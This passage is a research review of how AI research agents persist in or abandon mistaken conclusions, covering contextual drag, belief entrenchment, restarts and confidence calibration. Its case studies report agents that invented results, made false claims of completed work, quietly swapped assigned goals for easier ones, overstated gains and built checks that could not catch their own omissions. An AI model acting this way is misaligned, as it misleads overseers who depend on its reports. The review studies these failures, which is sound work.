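Reasoning models are vulnerable to a different effect, in which a failed attempt makes a similar error more likely in the next one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted the problems both from scratch and with one or two wrong solutions in its context, which it was told to check before writing its own. The wrong solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Strong open models solved each problem only some of the time, so the drop would probably be smaller on easy questions.

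The strongest models lost the least accuracy. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8% and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 99.4%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four open models on the same problems.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Wrong solution, labelled as wrong | Wrong solution that the model itself rejected |
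|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |

In the labelled version, the prompt repeatedly said that the solution's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. This nearly restored Nemotron-32B's accuracy, but GPT-OSS-120B did even worse than without the label. The last column overstates the models' performance because it includes only the runs in which they correctly rejected the solution. Even in those runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored far lower than it did from scratch.

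Knowing that an attempt was wrong may not help more because a model can reject an answer and still reuse the approach behind it. Cheng and colleagues studied this in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. They represented each answer as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers that a model wrote after seeing a failed attempt were closer to that attempt than answers it wrote from scratch, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as wrong. This similarity isn't always bad, since a small change may fix a failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues suggest that current models cannot fully reset their reasoning while the failed attempt is still in the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

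The effect can build up over repeated revisions. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it kept revising its own solutions, but rose when it instead wrote several independent solutions and chose the most common answer.

Keeping a record of discarded conclusions carries a risk, because a full account of the failed reasoning may steer the agent back towards it if it stays in the context. It is probably safer to record briefly what the agent tried and why it failed, and to keep the details in a file that the agent opens only when it needs them.

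### Corrections that never get through

An agent may also keep a mistake when the correction is available. To fix the mistake, it has to find the correction, read it, accept it and deliver a new answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested these steps separately on questions that require several linked facts from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

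Researchers tested whether four models would accept a correction. They first recorded a wrong answer that each model gave from memory, then put it back into the conversation as the model's own confident statement, along with passages that contained the right answer. Three of the models almost always accepted the correction, repeating their old answer in 0.6% to 3.0% of cases. The fourth, Nemotron, repeated it in 27.5% of cases, and its accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 73.2% when it saw the same passages without the old answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3%. Under the same pressure, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 12.6 points, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

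A confident earlier answer had more influence when the evidence was inconclusive. The model Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when given passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. When the conversation also included its earlier, confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of them. Inconclusive evidence is normal in research, and this result suggests that a confident note can stop an agent from suspending judgement when it should.

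In a second experiment, two of the models had to search for themselves. The table shows where each model lost the correction when its wrong answer was already in the conversation. The acceptance row comes from the first experiment, and the other rows come from the second.

| Step | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Find: the right page appeared in its own search results | 44% | 31% |
| Read: it opened a decisive source when the researchers put the right page first | 36% | 46% |
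| Accept: it did not repeat its confident wrong answer when it had the right passages | 97.9% | 72.5% |
| Deliver: it gave the right answer when it had the decisive passage from the start | 21 of 25 | 9 of 26 |

Better search results would have solved only part of the problem. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the relevant documents, but their accuracy hardly changed. This experiment used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Sticking to a wrong answer also doesn't fully explain Nemotron's failures when it was given the decisive passage. In 19 of 51 runs, counting those with and without the wrong answer, it had the passage from the start but searched until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

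In these tests the earlier answer was always wrong, so a model that dropped everything it had said would have looked ideal, but other experiments show the harm in doing that. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave two models false passages about questions they could answer correctly on their own, and their accuracy fell to 8.2% and 12.0%. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested how models that answer questions about images respond to both false objections and true corrections. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false objections least often, but it also accepted the fewest true corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted many more corrections, so a model can resist false objections and still accept true corrections.

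### Doubts lost in notes and summaries

On a long run, an agent summarises its work to save space. Suppose it writes on day one, "The filter gained two points, but I trained only one model on each side." On day two, it might shorten this to "The filter adds two points." On day three, it would have no reason to suspect the finding was weak.

Pagadala and colleagues compared two wordings of the same wrong answer. When the conversation said "My best guess is" followed by the answer, "but I'm not sure", Nemotron repeated the answer in 7.5% of cases despite having the right passages. When it said "The answer is", Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%. The other three models usually accepted the correction with either wording. A summary that removed the doubt could therefore make a mistake much harder to correct, at least for Nemotron, but the study did not test summaries and direct evidence is thin.

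*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in the final reports of three systems in which several agents do research together, and attributed 52.6% to 100% of them to the coordinating agent. But in the two systems for which it gives a breakdown, most of that agent's mistakes involved citations, and it did not count cases where a doubt was left out. One of the failed ALFWorld runs that Sinha and colleagues examined is more relevant, because the agent's early memory notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had seen there, and its later notes followed the same pattern. However, those notes left out facts rather than doubts. A proper test would give an agent findings with known weaknesses, have it summarise them several times, and check whether it still retested the weak ones.

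### Belief entrenchment and the Martingale Score

Researchers often can't tell whether an agent is right to stand by a conclusion, because they don't know the true answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern in how a model's beliefs change. It defines *belief entrenchment* as a systematic tendency to move further towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. When a model has this tendency, an observer can partly predict how its belief will change from the starting belief alone.

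If a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, this kind of prediction should be impossible. In the earlier calculation, the agent gave the filter an 80% chance of working before a strong rerun. The rerun had a 34% chance of showing no gain, which would lower the probability to 47%, and a 66% chance of showing a gain, which would raise it to 97%. The average of the two outcomes is

$$0.34 \times 0.47 + 0.66 \times 0.97 \approx 0.80,$$

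which is where the agent started. An agent that expected the rerun to make it more confident on average should already have been more confident. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the change in it, then

$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0.$$

To test it, He and colleagues collect many starting beliefs and the changes that followed, and fit a straight line:

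$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. In this invented example, three agents start with the same beliefs about four claims:

| Starting belief | Agent A, afterwards | Agent B, afterwards | Agent C, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
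| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Martingale Score** | **0.2** | **0** | **0** |

Agent A's belief always moves further from 0.5, in the direction it already leaned. Agent B changes its beliefs by more, but the starting belief doesn't predict the direction. Agent C never changes its beliefs.

He and colleagues applied the score to six language models as they reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate model read the written reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. For step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, and 0.103 on questions of opinion from the forum r/ChangeMyView. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 would rise by about 0.04 more per step than a belief of 0.5, a small difference that can add up over many steps. The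 score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. Asking models to be critical of their own views made little difference, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 without any instruction.

On forecasting questions, higher Martingale Scores went with worse predictions. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, models with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper acceptance, and suggest this is because acceptance decisions are noisy. The forecasting result is a correlation, even though they controlled for differences between models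 and prompts.

The table shows the score's most serious limitation. Agent C gets the same perfect score as agent B, although no evidence would change agent C's mind. An agent that adopted a false conclusion on day one and kept it to the end could also get a perfect score of zero. The score therefore detects beliefs that grow stronger without good reason, but not beliefs that never change. To detect those, researchers also need to measure how much an agent's beliefs change when it sees evidence that should change them.

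The score is more useful for detecting the opposite error. An agent that reset every belief to 0.5, regardless of the evidence, would score −1.

A positive score doesn't always mean entrenchment either. A model whose first guesses are too cautious will tend to move away from 0.5 as it reasons, and may become more accurate. The score also describes a whole set of beliefs, so it can't show whether an agent is entrenched about one conclusion. And He and colleagues studied models that were mostly thinking through a question, not receiving new experimental results, so a research agent would need a separate test.

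### Starting again with a clean context

If old text causes a mistake to persist, an agent could delete the text and start again. This would stop both self-conditioning and contextual drag, and avoid models' blind spot for errors in their own answers. But it would also remove the agent's correct findings from the context.

Whether a restart is worthwhile depends on how likely the earlier answer is to be right. Let $q$ be that probability. Let $C$ be the agent's accuracy with a clean context, $R$ its accuracy with a right earlier answer in view, and $W$ its accuracy with a wrong one. Keeping the earlier answer gives better accuracy when

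$$q > \frac{C - W}{R - W}.$$

In Pagadala and colleagues' search tests, Qwen3.5 answered 29% of questions correctly with no earlier answer in the conversation, 46% with a right one and 26% with a wrong one. At those rates, the earlier answer was worth keeping if it had more than a 15% chance of being right. This threshold was much higher for GPT-OSS-20B on the tournament problems. It scored 58.6% from scratch and 20.5% after a wrong solution, so the threshold would be 48% even if it always succeeded after a right one. These are rough figures from short tasks, calculated as if all wrong answers were equally harmful, but they suggest that no single rule about restarting will suit every model.

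Cheng and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a restart without losing the useful work. In one method, the model first writes a general strategy without seeing the old solution, then uses that strategy to pick out the steps worth keeping. On the tournament problems, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below the 58.6% it scored starting from scratch. It raised Nemotron-32B's from 65.5% to 92.0%, well above the 80.4% it scored from scratch. The method at least doubles the computation, and it depends on the model's judgement of which steps are sound.

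They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to check an earlier solution and start afresh if it found an error. On another set of competition problems, the training raised the model's accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% when the earlier solution was wrong, but the trained model made worse use of correct solutions.

*Mozi* (2026) proposes dividing drug-discovery work into stages instead of running it in one continuous context. The system checks the output of each stage before the next one can use it. This limits how much old reasoning accumulates, but a false finding that passes the check enters the next stage with more authority than it deserves.

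For the data filter, a sensible compromise would be to give a fresh session the question, the code and the raw scores from every run, but not the sentence "the filter adds two points". The new session could then judge the evidence without first reading the old conclusion, and the agent would not have to repeat any experiments. The scaffold would also have to tell the new session that the default settings apply the filter. Otherwise the agent would keep training on filtered data even with the original claim gone from its context.

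## What research agents have done with failing conclusions

Most of the experiments on persistent mistakes used short tasks in which researchers planted an error or supplied the correction. In a whole research task, the agent has to decide for itself whether a disappointing result counts against its hypothesis, its method or the entire project. Several groups have read the traces of such runs and found that agents held on to some conclusions too long and discarded others too early, sometimes in the same run. Agents also avoided the decision through habits such as adding caveats.

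### Evidence that changed nothing

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing the results. The researchers labelled each step in a sample of the traces by its role in the reasoning, and counted how many of those traces contained certain patterns.

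| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. The 68% includes every trace with at least one unused result, whether or not the result mattered. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82% of traces), where they were also most successful, so many of the ignored results probably did no harm. In tasks that depended on hypotheses, agents still ignored evidence in 60% of traces.

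The 68% covers both entrenchment and inattention, which need different remedies. Reminding an inattentive agent to compare each result with its hypothesis might help, but an entrenched agent could still explain the result away.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On 25 traces that experts checked, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. All three models are now well behind the best available, so current agents may behave differently.

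Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a better start would help by beginning new runs with part of an old run already in the context. They took either the first one or two steps or nearly the whole run, from both successful and failed runs. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate, while steps from a failed run made little difference. On tasks that required hypotheses or long-range planning, only a nearly complete successful run helped, and such a run already contained most of the difficult decisions.

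Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix these habits. Their experiment suggests that an example of good reasoning is not enough, but they did not test an explicit belief record.

### Ideas dropped after weak tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

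One agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that lowered the model's accuracy, and it had to use something specific to how these models work. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no such alarm could exist and never changed direction again, though about 110 hours remained before the original deadline.

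In this run, the agent discarded six approaches too early, then kept a sweeping negative conclusion for days without the evidence to support it. If the agent's tests were no stronger than the weak rerun of the data filter, it would probably have dropped an approach that worked.

Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal is possible. Nguyen also wrote, from experience in the field, that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent may have lost nothing by dropping them. Dropping them was still premature, because the agent's own tests couldn't establish that they don't work.

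In the other run, the agent may have discarded a true finding because of a weak test. It was studying whether adjusting a language model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, can control its personality traits. The agent hoped to show that a trained trait would carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, thought such failures were largely due to the agent's small, handmade training sets, since the effects are difficult to produce.

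The order in which the agents tested their ideas made the damage worse. Kirgis and colleagues observed that the agents started with the most ambitious idea and moved to less ambitious ones as each failed. Weak tests therefore eliminated the most interesting ideas first, and the agents settled on the least interesting.

The agents had the resources to run better tests. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could have started helper agents with a clean context to try again, but rarely did. The researchers had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results.

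Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly moving from one hypothesis to another. By the time it began testing a candidate at larger scale, it had little money left. It too ended with weak tests and a negative finding, so neither spare money nor one particular scaffold explains the problem.

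The instructions may have contributed, because they required the agents to produce a paper and did not let them report that they had found nothing worth publishing. With that option, the TabPFN agent might have reported six failed attempts and left the question open, which is about as much as its evidence supported. But the requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for another approach with 110 hours left.

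Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or were locked into their first ideas. A software fault reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times, removing some of its context each time. The other agent had only five resets and failed in much the same way, so the fault was probably not the main cause.

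### Caveats in place of changes

In both Opus runs, a separate AI reviewer read the agent's drafts and accepted none of them in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without redesigning the experiments. This made the papers more honest, and Nguyen praised how thoroughly one of them stated its limitations. But the agents did this instead of deciding whether to abandon the approach.

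The reviewer had raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as the handpicked personality traits, but it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. The agents also had several outside reviewing tools. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports despite the less favourable reviews. This is closer to entrenchment, because they gave extra weight to the verdict that let them continue.

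Even so, the repeated rejections were weaker evidence than they may seem, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. An agent that abandoned its project whenever such a reviewer objected would eventually abandon a good one.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar behaviour. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and specified what a successful result would have to show. Nine agents each attempted every project, with no time limit. After an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review its work and continue. None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements.

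Lee and colleagues then examined 64 of the traces by hand. In 58, the agent accepted its own work after inadequate checks. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but settled for a weaker solution or only documented the failure. In 21, it replaced its assigned work with something smaller or easier, such as fewer experiments. This substitution resembles changing the goal to avoid discarding a conclusion.

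GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new way to model the forces between atoms. Its method beat the existing one when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. It also missed its target for learning from fewer examples and performed worse on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway. It did not claim success, so it was not entrenched in a false conclusion, but it stopped working on the method without replacing it.

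It is unclear whether the agent should have continued, because nobody had carried out these projects before and nobody knows whether every target can be reached. Lee and colleagues object to agents abandoning an objective that a scientist had set, not to negative findings as such, but some of the 34 agents may have been right to stop.

### Papers that contradict the evidence

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, which looked for problems such as invented results or numbers the logs did not support. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

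| Agent's model | Passed every item | Passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 0 each | 0 each |

A single violation was enough to fail, but the last six models did no better under the more lenient standard. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect bias toward its own way of working. The most common problems were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68).

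An agent can make a false claim without dismissing any evidence against it. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, so the check could not reveal the omission. The check showed 41 of 41 runs finished, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

Other false claims are leftovers from conclusions the agent has already corrected. In one run, Claude Opus 5 repeatedly found reworded copies of outdated statements in its paper, including in the abstract and conclusion. Its automatic check had missed one because it searched for digits and the agent had written the number as a word. The agent fixed these copies, but they show how a claim can remain after an agent has decided to drop it, much as the data filter can remain in the default settings.

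In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated these results. The overstatement could reflect entrenchment or just a habit of presenting work favourably. GPT-5.6 Sol had reported a negative result honestly in Kirgis and colleagues' test, so honest reporting in one task doesn't guarantee it in another.

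### Where agents discarded well

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the Opus agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about selective reporting beforehand, seven had expected it. The agents started with marketable claims and gave them up. The agent studying personality traits compared its method with a rival one on the same training budget and accepted the result, which overturned its main claim.

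These agents also caught some mistakes. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the two runs, helper agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

When an agent gives up an attractive claim, that is good evidence that it isn't clinging to its conclusions, but it doesn't show that the claim was false. The personality-trait agent's early decision to drop its most ambitious claim was honest but probably premature.

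In one of the traces that Lee and colleagues examined, an agent was developing a strategy for choosing where to take measurements and had to compare it with two published strategies. On a three-dimensional problem, both published strategies did worse than random sampling, which contradicted the original paper. The agent tested two explanations and rejected both because neither accounted for the gap. It then reported that the cause was unknown instead of choosing the more plausible explanation.

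The agent handled the two explanations well, but the larger problem was that its reproduction of the published strategies might have been faulty, which would undercut every comparison with them. Its program still classed the new strategy as a "substantial" improvement over the published ones on the same three-dimensional problem. Lee and colleagues counted this as insufficient backtracking because the agent documented the failed reproduction and moved on.

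*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of agents reversing their decisions. Organon is an agent that searches for better computer programs and can rewrite its own search method as it goes. It can make up to 100 attempts at each task, and a fixed evaluator scores every program. Over 21 tasks, it changed its method a median of 11 times per task. In 12 of the 21 runs, it later withdrew at least one of those changes.

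In one run, the agent gave some of the work to a different language model. After ten programs, the scores were no better and a batch took 45 minutes instead of 20, so the agent switched back. In another run, the agent noticed that a rule meant to keep the strongest programs was keeping the five weakest. Correcting the rule brought back a program the agent had discarded, and the best program of the run descended from it. The program could be recovered only because the agent had saved the discarded programs and their scores.

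Organon also recognised when a failure was not caused by the idea it was testing. In a task about speeding up a calculation on graphics processors, seven of its first eight programs failed. The agent traced this to the evaluation software, which handled programs incorrectly if one line was indented. With that line moved, one of the failed programs ran 12.44 times as fast as the standard version. An agent that blamed the program's design for the failure would have discarded it.

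The agent withdrew some conclusions on little evidence. In one run, it stopped trying to repair failed programs after the only repaired one scored badly. In another, it used an alternative language model for three programs, one of which set the record for the run, then went back to the usual model for its last four attempts. Ahmed and colleagues ran each task once, so they can't tell which reversals improved the result.

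### A score, a discrepancy or a stronger model

Organon's agent could see from the score whether a change to its method had helped. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such measure for whether a research direction was worth pursuing. A related contrast points the same way. After some trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold. It gave too much weight to a single example and made sweeping changes that didn't solve the main problems. Organon's agent also rewrote its own procedures, but it could test each change on further attempts and undo it. (The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.)

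A score is not enough by itself. The models in Epoch AI's task overstated their gain even though it was measurable. GPT-5.6 Sol could see that its method for modelling atoms had missed its targets, but this did not lead it to try another. When a score shows a failure, the agent still has to work out what is at fault and whether to continue.

Many of the good decisions began with a specific discrepancy that the agent could investigate. Organon's agent compared what its rules were supposed to do with records of what they had done. The TabPFN agent checked a surprising result and found a mistake in the statistics. Both agents could find the fault in a particular file or calculation. The TabPFN agent could not have learned from any file that its whole approach had reached a dead end, or that its tests had been too weak to reject the alternatives. Current agents seem to be better at correcting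 parts of a project than at reconsidering the whole project.

Stronger models help with some of this. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed it on none. But honest reporting is only part of the task, and GPT-6 Astra did not meet all of the scientists' success conditions on any project. Ríos-García and colleagues found that stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but connected them in much the same way as weaker models did. Organon's agent made its corrections using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is not among the strongest current models.

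None of these studies varied the three factors separately, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The agent with the data filter has both a measurable score and a visible discrepancy, and existing agents have handled such decisions fairly well. They would have more trouble deciding whether cleaning the data was a promising way to improve the model at all.

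## What an agent's confidence is worth

An agent that uses the cost threshold needs to know how likely a conclusion is to be true. The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model, which will state one for almost any claim. A stated probability can be useful or useless in two ways.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the conclusions it holds with 70% confidence are true. It discriminates well if it gives true conclusions higher confidence than false ones, whatever the absolute numbers. In this invented example, three agents each hold ten conclusions, six true and four false.

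| | Confidence in the six true ones | Confidence in the four false ones | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 95% for all | 85% for all | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Agent C | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The last three columns use standard measures:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups conclusions with similar scores, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that are true in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is perfect.
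- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true conclusion has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- The *Brier score*, the squared-error measure that He and colleagues used for forecasts, reflects both properties. Lower is better.

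Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish true conclusions from false ones. Agent B distinguishes them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. If keeping a false conclusion is as harmful as discarding a true one, an agent should discard any conclusion in which its confidence is below 0.5. Under this rule, agents A and B both keep all ten conclusions, while agent C discards three of the false ones and two true ones.

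Agent B's problem is easy to fix. Once past cases show that its claims at 85% are usually false, a developer can convert that score to a low probability, and the agent will discard the right four. No conversion can help agent A, which has to keep everything or discard everything. A discard rule therefore needs discrimination above all. It also needs calibration if it compares the score with a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but not if it only picks which conclusion to retest next.

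### How agents rate their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate sessions of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after reviewing the finished code. In one version of the final review, the researchers told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

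| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished code did not improve their estimates, though with 100 tasks the differences between the AUROC columns could be due to chance. Newer models may do better.

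Prompting the models to look for bugs made their estimates less overconfident. But it lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence by about the same amount whether the code worked or not, so it added no information about which code worked. Rescaling that model's ordinary estimates reduced their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, a much larger reduction than the bug-finding prompt achieved. Rescaling can't improve a ranking, however, so the rescaled model is a real example of agent A.

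Growing doubt partway through a run is a poor reason to quit. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so an agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned plenty of good work.

### When confidence becomes informative

The most detailed study of how confidence changes during a run is *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026). It tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web; its Chinese counterpart; and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The models could search and open pages up to 80 times, made eight attempts at each question and stated their confidence at every step.

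At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted well whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, its AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Four measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words were no better at that point, and combining all five signals didn't help. Even 90% of the way through, every signal had an AUROC below 0.70.

Calibration was poor throughout. At the midpoint, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The gap is partly because the models were asked whether their next step would turn up something useful, which it can do even in a run that eventually fails. Li and colleagues also asked one model, on two of the benchmarks, how likely it was to reach the right answer, and its confidence was again a poor guide until near the end. The final scores ranked answers well, but they still averaged 65% and so overstated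 how often the answers were right.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes in search direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won Nobel Prizes, and finally found him by combining the clues. Its 70% confidence at the first step was in an approach it soon dropped.

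On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Both figures are probably too low, because the program that detected the changes looked for phrases such as "try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the changes that human readers found. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change in a run, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

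Hard questions could have caused both the changes of direction and the poor early estimates. To check, Li and colleagues split one model's BrowseComp questions into easy, medium and hard. In all three groups, AUROC was close to chance just before the last change of direction and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps later. But the agent also has more evidence later in the run, and this check doesn't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of settling on a direction.

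They then compared two ways of using confidence. In the first, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent stops to reflect and tries to find a better next step when its confidence falls below 80%. In the second, the agent finishes the task, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts again and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. For the same number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

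Applied at the end of a run, the 90% limit caught 76% of the failed runs, and 12% of the runs it flagged had the right answer. Applied halfway through, it caught 96% of the failures, but it flagged nearly every run, and 36% of the flagged runs were going to succeed. Stepping in at that point often interrupts an agent that would have changed direction on its own.

Stepping in midway may work better on other tasks. In their own tests on simulated household tasks, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.17. A simpler version, which only kept each step's confidence and the reasons for it in the agent's context, reduced the error to 0.11. This is some evidence for keeping doubts in an agent's notes, though it concerns calibration, not discrimination.

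### From answers to research conclusions

The 0.85 may not hold for research. An agent that finds a page about a headmaster who fits every clue has good reason to be confident, but the agent with the data filter never finds a page that confirms the two-point gain. All five models in Li and colleagues' study had a lower AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam than on BrowseComp, perhaps because agents can less often recognise the answer to an expert question on sight.

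Research also has no obvious last step. The agent accepts the filter on day one of a project that may run for weeks. It would be more promising to treat the filter comparison as a small task of its own, which ends when the agent writes down its finding. The agent would then state its confidence once it has settled on an interpretation. None of these studies tested whether confidence at that point predicts which findings hold up.

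Research may be more favourable than web search in one respect. Searching the web leaves nothing behind, but a research agent edits code and changes settings, which makes it harder to switch direction. Li and colleagues tested three of their models on command-line tasks, where actions also have lasting effects. The agents changed direction much less often, and the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. But lasting effects also make restarting slow, since a week of experiments takes another week to repeat, compared with minutes for a web search.

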